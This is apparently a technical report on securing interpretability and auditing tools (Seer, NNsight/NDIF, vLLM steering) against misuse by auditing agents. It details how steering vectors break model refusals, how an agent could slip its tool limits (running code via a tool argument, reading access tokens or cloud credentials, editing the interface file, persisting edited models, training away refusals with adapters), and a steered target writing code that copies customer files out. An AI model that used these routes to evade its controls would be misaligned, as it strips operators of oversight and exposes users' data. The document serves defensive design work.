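Suppose the model refuses when the score w·h is above 6. With w = (1, 1) and h = (3, 4), the score is 7 and the model refuses. Steering along v = (1, 0) with α = −2 lowers the score to 5, and the model complies. With α = +2, the score rises to 9, further above the threshold, and the model still refuses. The first coordinate could represent anything, including something unrelated to refusal, such as a preference for JSON.

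This picture explains why an unrelated vector can have an effect and why its sign matters, but it is incomplete. In it, the shift α(w·v) is the same for every request, so a vector that breaks refusal on one request should also break it on every request with a lower score. Korznikov and colleagues found only a slight tendency of this kind.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards various traits. With plain harmful prompts, steering typically changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. When the prompts also used one of two simple jailbreak templates, some vectors raised the rate by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. A vector's label was a poor predictor of its effect on refusals. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made models refuse more, including on harmless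 requests, while one for self-awareness made them refuse less.

The angle between each vector and the model's refusal direction was a better predictor. In five of the six models, it explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on prompts with one of the templates, but in the smallest model it explained almost none. A server could compute the angle before it runs an intervention and reject vectors that point away from refusal.

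The check would miss many SAE features, though. The 30 most harmful features in *The Rogue Scalpel* had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016, so the overlap was close to chance. Vectors computed from contrasting examples, like those of Li and colleagues, can overlap with refusal much more. An operator who relies on the angle alone is therefore protected mainly against vectors of this kind.

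Correcting a vector is harder than flagging it. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from their vectors, the effect on unsafe answers fell by an average of about 15–25% in the larger models and 11% in the smallest. They suggest that refusal may occupy several directions, or that later layers may add the removed component back. An ICML 2026 workshop paper listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning describes a search for the single direction whose removal from the steering vector best restores safety, and reports a substantial improvement even against unseen types of attack. If this result holds up, operators could correct approved vectors before making them available, though they would still need to test the corrected versions.

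Steering also disturbs behaviours other than refusal. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark covering nine aspects of safety, including bias and hallucination, found that interventions on one routinely affected others. These side effects can mislead auditors as well as create a hazard. Auditors sometimes use steering to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, changing this awareness alters a model's compliance with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the effect differ between models. An auditor who sees more harmful answers after such steering therefore needs to compare them with answers produced under an irrelevant vector, a comparison that the AuditBench tool lacked.

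### Capping strength and restricting layers

Lower steering strengths should disturb a model less, but the available data don't identify a safe strength. In Qwen2.5-7B, 313 random directions each produced compliance with at least five harmful requests at strength 0.5, and in Llama 3.1 8B, 387 did so at 0.75. Both strengths are below those at which other models' compliance with the bomb-making request peaked. A useful cap might have to be lower still, and it would have to be specific to a model and layer.

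A cap on the raw multiplier α does not carry over between models. With representation engineering, the multiplier that worked best on GPT-oss-20B was 400 times the one for Llama-3.3-70B. Operators should therefore express the cap relative to the length of the model's activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did, and have the server compute it. Otherwise an agent could keep α within its limit and still steer strongly by supplying a very long vector.

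Restricting steering to late layers would reduce harmful compliance if the result for Llama 3 8B holds elsewhere, but it might also make the tool useless. AuditBench steered at layer 40 of 80, in the middle of the network, which is where random steering did the most harm in Llama 3 8B. None of these studies measured usefulness and harm at the same set of layers, so an operator would have to measure both before choosing a layer.

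These results give little support for limiting a tool to one layer at a time. Universal steering changes every layer and representation engineering changes only some, but universal steering did better on only four of the seven models where either method worked. The two methods also compute different vectors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of layers.

Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model for safety before deployment and again whenever the vector, layers or strength change. This suits an auditing tool with a short list of approved settings. An agent that picks a new vector every few minutes would need new tests each time, which is a strong practical reason to restrict it to such a list.

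### Screening the output

Some harmful answers will remain however carefully an operator chooses the settings. At a compliance rate of 1%, an agent that sends 1,000 harmful requests to a steered model should expect about 10 harmful answers, and at 13% about 130. Because the failures depend on the combination of vector and request, they are easier to recognise in the answer than to predict from the vector. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* also recommends safeguards that process the output.

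Output filters can also fail. Goodfire removed features from its API and filtered inputs and outputs, but the scam email still came through that API. If the filters were running at the time, they missed it. A filter that looks for refusal phrases would misclassify an answer that opens with a disclaimer and then complies. The "brand identity" feature produced this pattern, among others.

An operator also should not reuse the judge from *The Rogue Scalpel* as is to screen outputs. The judge seldom labels a safe answer unsafe, which helps a study avoid overstating the rate of harmful answers. For a screen, the more important error is labeling a harmful answer safe, and the human check did not cover those errors. The judge also treats incoherent text as safe even if it mentions harmful facts, which makes sense for counting jailbreaks but is risky in a screen. An operator would need to test the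 screen on harmful answers from steered models, whose style may differ from that of ordinary jailbreaks.

### Logs, people and tools

Harmful output should be screened as it leaves the access-controlled audit log, before it can enter a published report or a message to someone outside the audit. A filter between the target model and the log would remove harmful answers that may be the evidence the auditor wanted. If the agent only needs to know whether refusal failed, the server can return the judge's verdict without the text.

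A scam email or a set of dangerous instructions causes harm only if a person acts on it, but a tool may act on a model's output immediately. The first version of "The Rogue Scalpel" reports that Llama 3 8B was most vulnerable in the malware and hacking category, with 27% compliance. If an auditing agent runs the target's code to test it, one of those answers could attack the agent's own environment. None of the experiments connected the steered model to tools, so the percentages describe only text and don't estimate how often such an attack would succeed. Until someone measures that, the server should store a steered model's output as plain data, and should not run its code or carry out its tool requests.

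## Seer: full notebook access or a fixed list of functions

Limits on steering strength, layers and vectors work only if software between the agent and the target model enforces them. An operator can write that software as a short list of functions the agent may call, or leave it out and let the agent program the machine directly. Seer, an open-source library for interpretability research with agents, supports both, so a researcher can run the same audit each way and compare the results.

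According to its funding page on Manifund, Seer has one main author, Arya Jakkli, and four other contributors. They built it to save researchers time, and they encourage users to modify all of it. They recommend the full notebook for open-ended exploration, and the fixed list of functions for controlled experiments or when the agent should be able to operate the model and do nothing else. Restricting the agent in this way is a form of access control, although the developers do not present Seer as a security product.

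### The full notebook

The operator starts with a short configuration that names a GPU, a model, software packages and any access tokens. Seer's *Simple sandbox usage* example uses Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. Seer rents the GPU from Modal, a cloud-computing company, then downloads the model, starts a Jupyter notebook and loads the model into it. A Jupyter notebook is a document made of code cells. Its user can run one cell, look at the result and write the next, and variables from earlier cells stay available.

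The agent runs on the user's computer. It sends cells to the notebook through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and the rented machine runs them and returns the results. The user can watch in a browser, and Seer saves a copy of the notebook. The script shuts the sandbox down when it ends.

In one of Seer's examples, the agent investigates a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers trained to assume its user is female. The agent has two helper files, one for extracting activations and one for steering. The sample code subtracts the activations on a neutral text from those on a biased text at layer 15 and steers with the difference at strength 2. In the next cell, the agent is free to change the layer or strength, write its own hook, overwrite a weight matrix or save the model to disk.

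The notebook also gives the agent whatever network access the machine has. According to Modal's *Networking and security*, a sandbox by default accepts no incoming connections and can't use the customer's other Modal resources, but it can connect to any public internet address. Modal lets customers block outgoing traffic or restrict it to listed addresses. Seer's documented settings include a time limit, one hour by default, but no network controls, so an operator who wants either restriction has to add it to Seer's code.

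An agent's changes to the model's files might outlast the sandbox, unlike changes to the loaded copy of the model. Seer's *Environment* explains that Seer stores downloaded models on a Modal volume, which persists after the sandbox ends, and reuses them in later runs. If the agent can write to that volume, an edited model could become the target of the next audit without anyone noticing. The operator can prevent this by making the volume read-only. Checking each file's hash (a short fingerprint that changes when the file does) before every run is a weaker precaution.

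### Functions marked @expose

Seer's other arrangement, ScopedSandbox, also loads the model on a rented machine, but the agent gets no notebook there. Instead, the operator writes an interface file that loads the model and defines functions. Seer's *Scoped Sandbox usage* explains that the agent can call only the functions the operator has marked with @expose, and the rest of the file stays hidden.

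Seer loads this file on the GPU machine and starts a server for remote procedure calls (RPC), which let a program on one computer run a function on another. When the agent calls a function, its computer sends the function's name and arguments to the server. The server runs the function on the same machine as the model and sends back the result.

The tutorial exposes two functions for Gemma 2 9B. One returns the model's number of layers, width and vocabulary size. The other, get_embedding, takes a text and returns the last layer's activations, averaged over all tokens. An agent with only these functions can read a little of the model's internal activity, but it cannot steer the model, save it or read a different layer.

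In Seer's *Scoped Sandbox*, a function must return data that fits into JSON, such as text, numbers and lists. The agent therefore receives copies of values and never a live object through which it could change the model. This rule restricts the type of result but not its size. Gemma 2 9B's residual stream is 3,584 entries wide, so get_embedding returns 3,584 numbers however long the text is. A function that returned the activations of all 42 layers for a text of 1,000 tokens would return about 150 million numbers and still satisfy the rule. So would a function that returned a weight matrix as a list. The operator has to cap the size of each result and check its contents.

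### One audit, from baseline to steered replay

Petri is an auditing tool in which an auditor agent holds test conversations with a target model and a judge model scores them. Seer's *Petri-Style Harness* describes a small version with a fixed list of functions. In the black-box variant, the target runs on a commercial service and the auditor has six conversation tools. In the white-box variant, the target is Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model running on the rented GPU, and the auditor also has three steering tools.

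| Function | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| set_target_system_message | Write the target's standing instructions |
| create_target_tool | Give the target a simulated tool |
| send_message | Send a message and, optionally, the first words of the reply |
| send_tool_call_result | Make up a result when the target uses a simulated tool |
| rollback_conversation | Return to an earlier point in the conversation |
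| get_transcript | Retrieve the conversation for the judge |
| get_contrastive_vector | Build a steering vector from two prompts |
| set_steering | Start adding a vector at a chosen strength |
| clear_steering | Stop adding it |

The sample task is to find out when the target would report wrongdoing, and to whom. The auditor, a Claude model, writes instructions that place the target in a company and asks, "What should I do about this security issue?" The target's answer without steering is the baseline.

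Next, the auditor calls get_contrastive_vector with the sentences "I should report this to my manager" and "I should leak this to journalists". The server computes a vector that points from the first sentence to the second and stores it under a name. The auditor applies this vector with set_steering at strength 1.5, rolls the conversation back to just before the question, and asks again. If the target now recommends going to the press, the auditor records the change. The auditor then calls clear_steering and retrieves the transcript, which a separate model scores.

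A changed answer is only a reason to investigate further. The vector contains every difference between the two sentences, including their topics (managers and journalists), and with a single pair the incidental differences can't average out. The target might also have answered differently the second time without steering. The auditor can check that by rolling back and repeating the baseline a few times, but it has no tool for adding a random vector as a control.

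The auditor has much more freedom here than the agents in AuditBench, which fixes the vector, layer and strength for them. The auditor can't supply a vector directly, but it writes both prompts, so it can build a vector for almost any contrast it can put into words, including one that affects refusal.

### What the list leaves open

Seer's developers suggest trying strengths from 0.5 to 3.0 and layers 20 to 50, though Qwen3-8B has only 36 layers. The documentation describes no enforced limit on strength, layer or number of calls. The only documented limit on how much the agent can do is the sandbox's time limit, which is one hour by default. If a steered answer takes ten seconds, the agent can collect 360 in that time.

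Steering also stays on until the auditor calls clear_steering. An auditor that forgets to call it, or loses track after an error, will treat steered answers as a new baseline. Rolling back the conversation removes messages, but Seer's description of the rollback tool does not mention removing the vector. The notebook's default is safer because its sample code installs the hook for a single block of code, and Python removes it when the block ends. An exposed function could do the same by adding the vector, generating one answer and removing the vector before returning. It should also record the vector, layer and strength next to that answer in the transcript, since the judge might otherwise blame the model for behaviour that the steering caused.

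One of the conversation tools, create_target_tool, takes code as an argument, which the auditor uses to describe a simulated tool. The server doesn't need to run this code, because the auditor makes up the tool's results itself. If the server did run it, the auditor could use this argument to run any code on the GPU machine, and the rest of the list would no longer restrict it.

Access tokens are another weakness. The white-box example puts a token for Hugging Face, the site that hosts the model, in the sandbox as an environment variable, a named value that any program on the machine can read, including the agent's own code in a notebook. Under the fixed list, the agent could get the token only through a carelessly written function, such as one that opens any file the agent names or returns detailed error messages. The example doesn't need the token. According to Seer's setup guide, only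 gated models, whose publishers make users accept terms first, require one, and Qwen3-8B is not gated. When a token is necessary, a separate program can download the model before the agent starts.

The fixed list does not protect the computer the agent runs on. Seer can give the agent the functions as MCP tools or as a library. An agent with only MCP tools does not need to run code, but an agent using the library has to run Python. In what Seer calls a local session, that Python runs on the researcher's computer, which holds the researcher's files and the Modal credential that started the sandbox. An agent that could read that credential would have the researcher's access to Modal, which allows much more than the listed functions do. The researcher should therefore choose MCP tools or run the agent in its own sandbox.

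### A permission record for one audit

An operator can close these gaps by writing the permission scope as a record and having the server check every call against it. The example record below is for the whistleblowing audit. It is not part of Seer, and its numbers are invented.

| Field | Permission |
|---|---|
| Target | One temporary copy of Qwen3-8B with a recorded hash |
| Operations | Conversation tools and steered replay; no raw activations, no saving of weights |
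| Layer | 18 |
| Vector source | Three vectors built and tested by the researchers: external reporting, autonomy, urgency |
| Strength limit | Added vector at most 0.3 times the average length of the activations at layer 18 |
| Call budget | 200 unsteered answers and 60 steered answers, including controls |
| Expiry | Two hours after the start, or the end of the audit if that comes sooner |
| Outputs | Full text to a restricted log, screened text to the agent, scores and a summary to the report |

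A single function replaces the three steering tools. The agent gives it the name of a vector and a multiplier α. The server returns three answers to the same message: one without steering, one with the vector and one with a random vector of the same length. The last two count towards the limit of 60, so the agent can make 30 comparisons.

Suppose the activations at layer 18 have an average length of 100 and the autonomy vector has a length of 40. The largest permitted α is then 0.3 × 100 / 40 = 0.75. Seer's own autonomy example uses a strength of 2.0, which would add a vector 0.8 times as long as the activations, so the server would refuse it. The limit of 0.3 is a placeholder, because nobody has established a safe strength for this model and layer.

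Suppose the agent has used 20 of its 60 steered answers and asks for a replay with the autonomy vector at α = 0.5. The added vector is 0.5 × 40 / 100 = 0.2 times the average length, which is within the limit. The vector is on the list, and the function always uses layer 18. The server runs the comparison, and the agent has 38 steered answers left.

Later, the target mentions loyalty to its employer, and the agent requests a new vector built from two sentences about loyalty. The vector isn't on the list, so the server refuses it at any strength. The idea may be a good one, or the target's text may have manipulated the agent into making the request, and the server can't distinguish the two cases. It forwards the request to a person, and the agent continues with the vectors it has.

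The agent then replays a different message with the autonomy vector at α = 0.5. The target, playing an employee, writes working code that copies customer files to an outsider. The record permits every part of this request because it limits the intervention, not the target's answer. Only the rule on outputs helps here, because it makes the server store the code as plain text without running it, and the agent sees a screened version.

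The server has to read the record from a place where the agent cannot write.

### Passing permissions on

The record covers one agent, but an agent may download a script or start a helper, and these need permissions of their own. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, propose a rule for this case as part of a design for confining general-purpose agents. They assume that agents are capable of sophisticated attacks and that someone will eventually lure them into making one. Their design has three scopes: a monitor that supervises the agent, the agent itself, and a sandbox for scripts from outside. For any file, process, network connection or device e, the rule is

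P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

where P is the set of permissions that a scope has for e, and ⊆ means "is contained in". If the agent may read a log but not change it, a script that the agent downloads may at most read the log.

Lu and colleagues count a ban on running code as a permission, called NoExecute. Counting the ability to run code as the permission would seem to break the rule, since a trusted program should face tighter limits on running unknown code than an untrusted one. The agent has NoExecute for every script and the sandbox does not, so scripts run only in the sandbox and the permission sets still nest.

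The rule also works for numerical limits if a range counts as a set. An agent that may steer at strengths up to 0.3 could allow a helper strengths up to 0.2, but not 0.5. For create_target_tool, the rule means that the GPU server may not run the auditor's code with the server's own privileges, because the code would then have access to the weights, which the auditor lacks.

Two other features of ClawLess would be useful in an audit. A permission called Visible lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it, so the agent could request a gated model while another program handles the token. Permissions can also change during a run. For example, an agent might have access to both a sensitive file and an outgoing connection, but lose the connection once it reads the file. An auditing agent would usually have to stay connected to the outside company that runs its model, and that company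 receives whatever the agent reads.

ClawLess uses an automated solver to check a policy for violations before the agent starts, then enforces the policy by inspecting system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. This is a poor way to limit steering, because an answer steered at strength 0.2 and one steered at 2 involve much the same system calls. The difference is in the numbers the GPU processes. The function server therefore has to enforce the limit on steering, while a system like ClawLess controls files and connections. Lu and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unknown how well ClawLess would contain a capable agent.

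*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through code, instead sorts permissions by risk. The read-only tier covers browsing files and analysing logs. The sandbox-edit tier adds changing files, running tests and temporarily installing software in an isolated workspace. Full access covers networks, credentials, publishing and destructive changes to files, and a person must approve each such action.

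Steering a temporary copy of a model fits the sandbox-edit tier, and so does editing its weights if the agent can't save them elsewhere. Exporting an edited model requires full access. The read-only tier suits model audits less well, because bulk activations can reveal much more than a log file.

Fu and colleagues also require a person to approve any change to the permission boundaries. In Seer's fixed-list mode, the interface file sets those boundaries. In the tutorial, this file is on the user's computer, in the folder above the agent's workspace. An agent that runs on that computer and can write to that folder could add a function to the file, and Seer would expose the new function the next time the user started the server.

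### Getting exploration back

A fixed list contains only the operations someone thought of in advance. In another of Seer's examples, the agent repeats an Anthropic experiment on Gemma 3 27B. The agent adds a vector for a concept such as oceans to the model's activations and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. It computes the vector by subtracting the average activations on several baseline texts from the activations on the concept.

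The white-box Petri tools cannot subtract the average of several baselines from a concept's activations, because get_contrastive_vector accepts exactly two prompts. Suppose the concept gives the activations (5, 2) and two baselines give (1, 1) and (3, 3). The average of the baselines is (2, 2), so the correct vector is (3, 0). The function can produce (4, 1) or (2, −1), depending on which baseline the auditor uses, but the auditor has no tool for averaging those two vectors, which would take one line of code in a notebook.

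The agent also loses the ability to fix a faulty tool, plot its results or change its method halfway through. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* calls a general-purpose notebook connection the most important tool its researchers have found for effective experimentation by agents, a judgement based on several months of use. Seer's developers report no audits run under both arrangements, so the number of findings a fixed list would miss is unknown. The AuditBench results give little reason to assume that freer steering would find more.

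An operator could restore much of this freedom in stages. Seer lets an agent work in a notebook while reaching the target model only through exposed functions. If the notebook runs on a separate machine that holds no weights or tokens, the agent can write any analysis code without gaining more access to the target. It could then plot and compare results freely, but still could not build the averaged vector.

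To let the agent develop and test a function that averages over several baselines, the operator could give it a full notebook with a stand-in, such as a public model from the same family, and block outgoing traffic. A person would then review the code, add limits and expose the function for the real target, with an expiry date in the permission record. Moving the code should be fairly easy, since Seer's notebook and Petri examples use the same steering files. But the agent would have to recompute its vectors for the target, and the stand-in would probably lack the behaviour under investigation, so the trial could show only that the method runs. The review takes time and can miss errors, although one short function is easier to check than everything an agent might do in a notebook.

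Staged access is worth the trouble mainly when the weights are secret or the model's internal activity is sensitive. Anyone can download Qwen3-8B, so an agent would gain nothing by stealing it. For a public model like this, giving the agent a full notebook from the start is reasonable if the machine holds no access tokens, outgoing traffic is blocked and the underlying isolation is sound. The operator would still need to keep the model's harmful answers in a restricted log and delete any edited copies of the model after the audit.

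## NNsight and NDIF: sending interventions to a model held elsewhere

A full notebook needs a copy of the model on a machine that the agent controls. A developer with secret weights is unlikely to hand over a copy, and even public models can be too large for most researchers to run. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over many GPUs on several machines. The alternative is to leave the model where it is and send the experiment to it.

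A researcher or agent writes an experiment with NNsight, an open-source Python library. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service developed at Northeastern University, then runs the experiment on a model that is already loaded. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) timed this on OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, using an experiment that copies activations from one run into another. On their own cluster node, loading the model took about 24 seconds and the experiment took 1.9 seconds. Through NDIF, setup took 0.4 seconds and the experiment took 2.7 seconds.

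A hosted model also stays under its host's control. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) points out that a developer cannot recall released weights, but a host can update a model on its server when someone discovers a new risk.

### The intervention graph

A neural network's computation can be drawn as a graph in which arrows connect values to the operations that use or produce them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented a design at ICLR 2025 in which the user's experiment is a second, smaller graph, called the intervention graph. A getter is an arrow that carries a value from the model into the experiment, and a setter carries a value back. For example, an experiment can double the output of layer 5 by using a getter to fetch the output, multiplying it by two, and using a setter to pass the result to layer 6.

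The combined graph must not contain a cycle. An intervention can read layer 5 and write to layer 10, but not the reverse, because the model needs layer 5's output to compute layer 10's. To use layer 10's output to change layer 5, a researcher has to run the model twice, and NNsight can bundle the two runs into one request. The rule ensures that the operations can be run in a valid order, but it doesn't prevent harmful interventions, since adding a harmful steering vector doesn't create a cycle.

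NNsight builds the graph before the model runs. The user's code operates on placeholders, and NNsight records each operation, converts the record to JSON and sends it to NDIF. During the run, the server deletes each value as soon as no remaining operation uses it. The server keeps any value that the user has marked with .save() and sends it back.

### Turning "truth" into "lie"

The paper's main example uses Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". It sets three neurons (internal values of the MLP) in layer 16 to 10 at the last token. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

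The setter acts just before the matrix W that converts the neurons into the MLP's contribution to the residual stream. If n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the neurons' original values and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their columns in W, the contribution changes by

Δ = (10 − n₁)w₁ + (10 − n₂)w₂ + (10 − n₃)w₃

The experiment is therefore a form of steering whose direction and strength depend on the input. Suppose the columns are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 4) and the neurons start at 0, 0 and 5. Setting all three neurons to 10 gives Δ = (10, 0) + (0, 20) + (20, 20) = (30, 40), which has length 50. If they were already at 10, the same request would change nothing.

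The user sends three positions and the number 10, and never sees W. This is convenient for the host, but it makes steering strength harder to limit. The request contains no α for the server to cap, so the server must measure Δ during the run. If the activations had an average length of 100, the limit of 0.3 in the example permission record for Seer would allow a change of length up to 30, so the server would refuse this larger one.

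The experiment ends by saving the model's output, which contains a score for every possible next token at every position. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a prompt of five tokens, including the start token, produces about 640,000 scores. The user's computer then finds the highest score at the last position. A similar example in NNsight's guide for AI agents finds the highest score on the server and saves only that token's ID. Both versions give the user the same token, so an operator who wants to limit egress can require the second whenever the audit needs only the model's answer.

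### Checking the graph, and what the check misses

Because the graph arrives as data, the server can examine the whole experiment before running it. NNsight covers 217 basic tensor operations. In the paper's design, NDIF accepts only operations on a list and gives users no direct access to the model's parameters. An operator could add rules that enforce a permission scope, such as refusing any setter outside layer 18 or any .save() on a very large value. NNsight can already work out the shapes of values without running the model, which helps users catch mistakes. A server could use the same technique to calculate the size of a result in advance.

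Ordinary Python code is much harder to check, because a program can decide at runtime which function to call and with what data. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, let researchers attach arbitrary code to hosted models. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, this made it unsafe for users to share a model, so each user needed a separate copy. NDIF's restrictions were meant to let many users share one copy, although keeping one user's interventions from affecting another's answers is a separate problem.

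However, users can do a lot with permitted operations. They can even reproduce the effect of changing the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input t by W, and the user wants to know what would happen if the matrix were W + D. Since

(W + D)t = Wt + Dt

the experiment can read t, compute Dt, and add it to the layer's output. In the earlier example, W had the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and t = (1, 1) gave Wt = (3, 4). If D has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), then Dt = (1, 0) and the layer's output becomes (4, 4), exactly as if someone had changed the first row of W to (2, 2).

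The user can also train the addition. One of the paper's code samples attaches a small adapter (two thin matrices whose product serves as D) to the last layer of Llama 3.1 70B and trains it on NDIF to make the model answer a blank prompt with "Paris". The model's stored weights don't change, so other users are unaffected, but the user can save the adapter and apply it in later requests.

Under the four levels of access, this user has permission only to change activations for one run, yet can fine-tune the model. A permission scope that forbids changes to stored weights but allows training loops therefore protects the host's copy without stopping an agent from training away the model's refusals. To prevent that too, the operator has to exclude training explicitly from the scope.

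### From a graph to source code

The developers later replaced the recorded graph with ordinary code. According to the guide, NNsight now extracts the user's code, compiles it and runs it in a worker thread, which waits whenever it needs a value that the model hasn't computed yet. Since version 0.5, the code can use normal Python conditions because it receives real tensors instead of placeholders. An agent can now write an experiment that steers the model only if a particular activation is high.

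Since version 0.5.16, NNsight has sent this code to the server as source code (Fiotto-Kaufman, 2026). It previously sent bytecode, a compiled form that depends on the version of Python. The change lets a user with Python 3.10 work with a server that has Python 3.11. The new version uses cloudpickle, a library for packaging Python objects, and has a `register` function for sending the user's own modules "by value", so that their code travels with the request. A module sent by name must already be installed on the server.

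These changes make NNsight easier to use, and source code is easier for a person to review than bytecode. But the server now receives a program instead of a list of operations. A filter that searches the text for forbidden names can miss a function that the program selects while it runs. Unpacking a pickled object can also execute code, so the server has to sandbox the request before unpacking it. An automated reviewer of the 0.5.16 changes reported no security issues, but it was reviewing the NNsight library, and the security of submitted code depends mostly on the server.

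Using a thread matters because threads in the same process share memory. If NDIF runs requests as the guide describes, submitted code runs in a process that also holds at least part of the model. Restricting that code from within Python is difficult. *Running Untrusted Python Code* quotes a warning about pysandbox, an earlier attempt, that its security depended on the whole Python core, including more than 126,000 lines of C code in just two directories. The writer instead restricted the process with seccomp, a Linux feature that limits the requests a program can make to the operating system.

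The Software Sustainability Institute's survey of ways to run submitted Python code describes two other options. One is to accept only a restricted subset of the language, which would return NNsight partway to its original design. The other is to run the code in a separate process controlled by a trusted program. This gives stronger protection, but a steering experiment needs activations in the middle of a run, so the server would have to keep passing them between the two processes.

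### What NDIF documents

According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free for education and research users who have a US affiliation or collaborator and create an account through CILogin. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists open models such as Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-20B. People outside the US can use NNsight on their own hardware, and they can also run the server, since its code is available under the MIT licence.

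It is less clear what submitted code may do. The 2024 paper describes a list of permitted operations. NNsight's documentation for version 0.5.14 has a section called "Python Module Whitelist", which suggests that NDIF now restricts code by module, either in addition or instead. A list of module names is a weaker control than a list of tensor operations, because one module can contain many functions. It also can't establish that a module the user sends by value is safe, so the server would need to check that module's contents.

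*National Deep Inference Fabric*, the README for NDIF's server, tells developers to run the server's services in Docker containers. Neither the README nor NNsight's package page for version 0.8.4 explains whether submitted code runs in its own process, can open network connections, or can read the server's files. A container around the whole service would protect the rest of the machine, but it would not separate the submitted code from the model inside.

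NDIF may have good protections that these documents leave out. Even so, an operator who wants to run the software with secret weights should not assume that the current version has the safeguards the paper describes. The server's source code is public, so the operator can inspect it and test the isolation before loading the weights.

The documentation shows that data can leave the server in more ways than `.save()`. According to the guide, NDIF captures the output of print statements and sends it to the user as log messages. The 0.5.16 changes also support hybrid execution, in which the server pauses a job, has the user's computer run part of the code, and receives the results. Any activations needed for that part must first leave the server. An egress limit that counts only saved values would miss both channels.

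NNsight's developers expect AI agents to use the library, and the package page has instructions for adding NNsight skills to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each request to NDIF needs an API key, which the operator should store where the agent can't access it.

A separate program can hold the key and submit the agent's requests. That program shouldn't forward the agent's Python code, because it would have the same difficulty checking the code as the server does. It could offer the agent a fixed list of functions, as Seer does, and generate the NNsight code itself. The operator would not have to host the model.

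### Public and secret weights need different limits

One of the paper's requirements is that users can express any experiment they could run with PyTorch on their own hardware. The paper therefore lists weight updates and training loops among the things NNsight can do, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' project page adds access to model parameters. This freedom is fine on a researcher's own computer, but on a shared server it conflicts with the need for restrictions. How serious the conflict is depends on whether the weights are secret.

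A service that hosts public weights has little reason to stop users from reading parameters, since they could download the whole model elsewhere. It mainly has to prevent them from overwriting the shared copy, using more than their share of computing time, or attacking the machine.

A host that keeps a model's weights secret must forbid users from reading parameters and also restrict some standard experiments. In the logit lens, for example, the user applies the model's final layers to activations from an earlier layer to see which word the model would choose at that point. But a user who can pass any input through one of the model's matrices and save the results can work out what the matrix contains. The host could offer the logit lens as a fixed function that accepts only activations from a real run and returns only the top few words. An auditor could use that function but could not adapt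 the method or invent a similar one.

Bau's plan for closed models relies partly on limits on outgoing data. He argues that such limits are practical because NNsight lets users do their work on the server and download very little. The guide's example, which downloads only a single token, supports his point. But a strict limit forces more of the analysis onto the server, which then has to accept more complicated code. For instance, an auditor who wants to train a sparse autoencoder needs many activations, and must either export them or run a training loop on the server that holds the secret weights.

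### Interfaces that accept no user code

Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each host some of a model's layers, keeps all experimental code on the user's machine, so the servers have no need to inspect it. To intervene, the user downloads the activations at some layer, changes them locally and uploads the result, which adds network traffic. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the two systems over a connection of about 60 megabytes per second, Petals matched NDIF on ordinary inference but was much slower with interventions. Every intervention in Petals also exports activations, which is a drawback when the weights are secret.

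Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025 for fine-tuning open models, offers a short list of operations instead. The training program runs on the user's own computer and calls functions on the server. One function, `forward_backward`, computes how the weights should change for a batch of examples, another applies the change to an adapter, and a third generates text. No function in the launch version let the user read or replace an activation.

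An auditor could use an interface like this to test whether a little fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability, but not to steer the model or ablate a feature. Although users submit no code, their training examples can still change the model's behaviour, and an agent could choose examples that train away refusals. The operator would need to screen the training data and the resulting model, but there would be little risk of submitted code attacking the server.

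| Design | What the server accepts | Audits it supports | Audits it does not suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention graph, as in the 2024 paper | Listed tensor operations | Steering, ablation and small adapters on a shared model | Methods that need unlisted operations or other software |
| Submitted code, as in later NNsight versions | Python code and the user's own modules | Experiments that adapt to what they find, and new methods | Audits of secret weights, unless strong isolation surrounds the code |
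| Petals | Activations changed on the user's machine | Occasional steering with analysis code that stays private | Repeated interventions at many layers, or audits of secret weights |
| Tinker at launch | Training examples and settings | Fine-tuning to bring out hidden behaviour | Anything that reads or changes activations |
| A separate copy for each user, as with Garçon | Arbitrary code | Almost any audit by trusted staff | Audits by outsiders, or by many users at once |

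Whoever operates the server can see what an outside auditor is testing. Bau suggests neutral hosts because application developers may not want to give their fine-tuning data to a model developer that could compete with them. A neutral host would also keep an auditor's tests private from the company under audit, but the company would have to trust the host with its weights.

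## vLLM-Lens and vLLM Hook: keeping steering out of other users' requests

NDIF shares its models among researchers, who expect experiments on the server. Developers have since added steering to vLLM, an open-source inference engine that companies use to serve customers. An inference engine loads a model and answers many requests at once. An audit can now run on the same software as a live service, or on the same loaded copy of the model. On a shared copy, a small error in tracking which requests to steer could change a customer's answer.

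### Steering one request among many

A GPU is most efficient when it processes many tokens at once, so vLLM uses dynamic batching, also called continuous batching. The engine assembles a new batch before every pass through the model (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026, *OrigaMI*). A new request contributes the tokens of its prompt, while one partway through its answer contributes only its latest token. The engine stacks the activations from all the requests into one table, with a row for each token.

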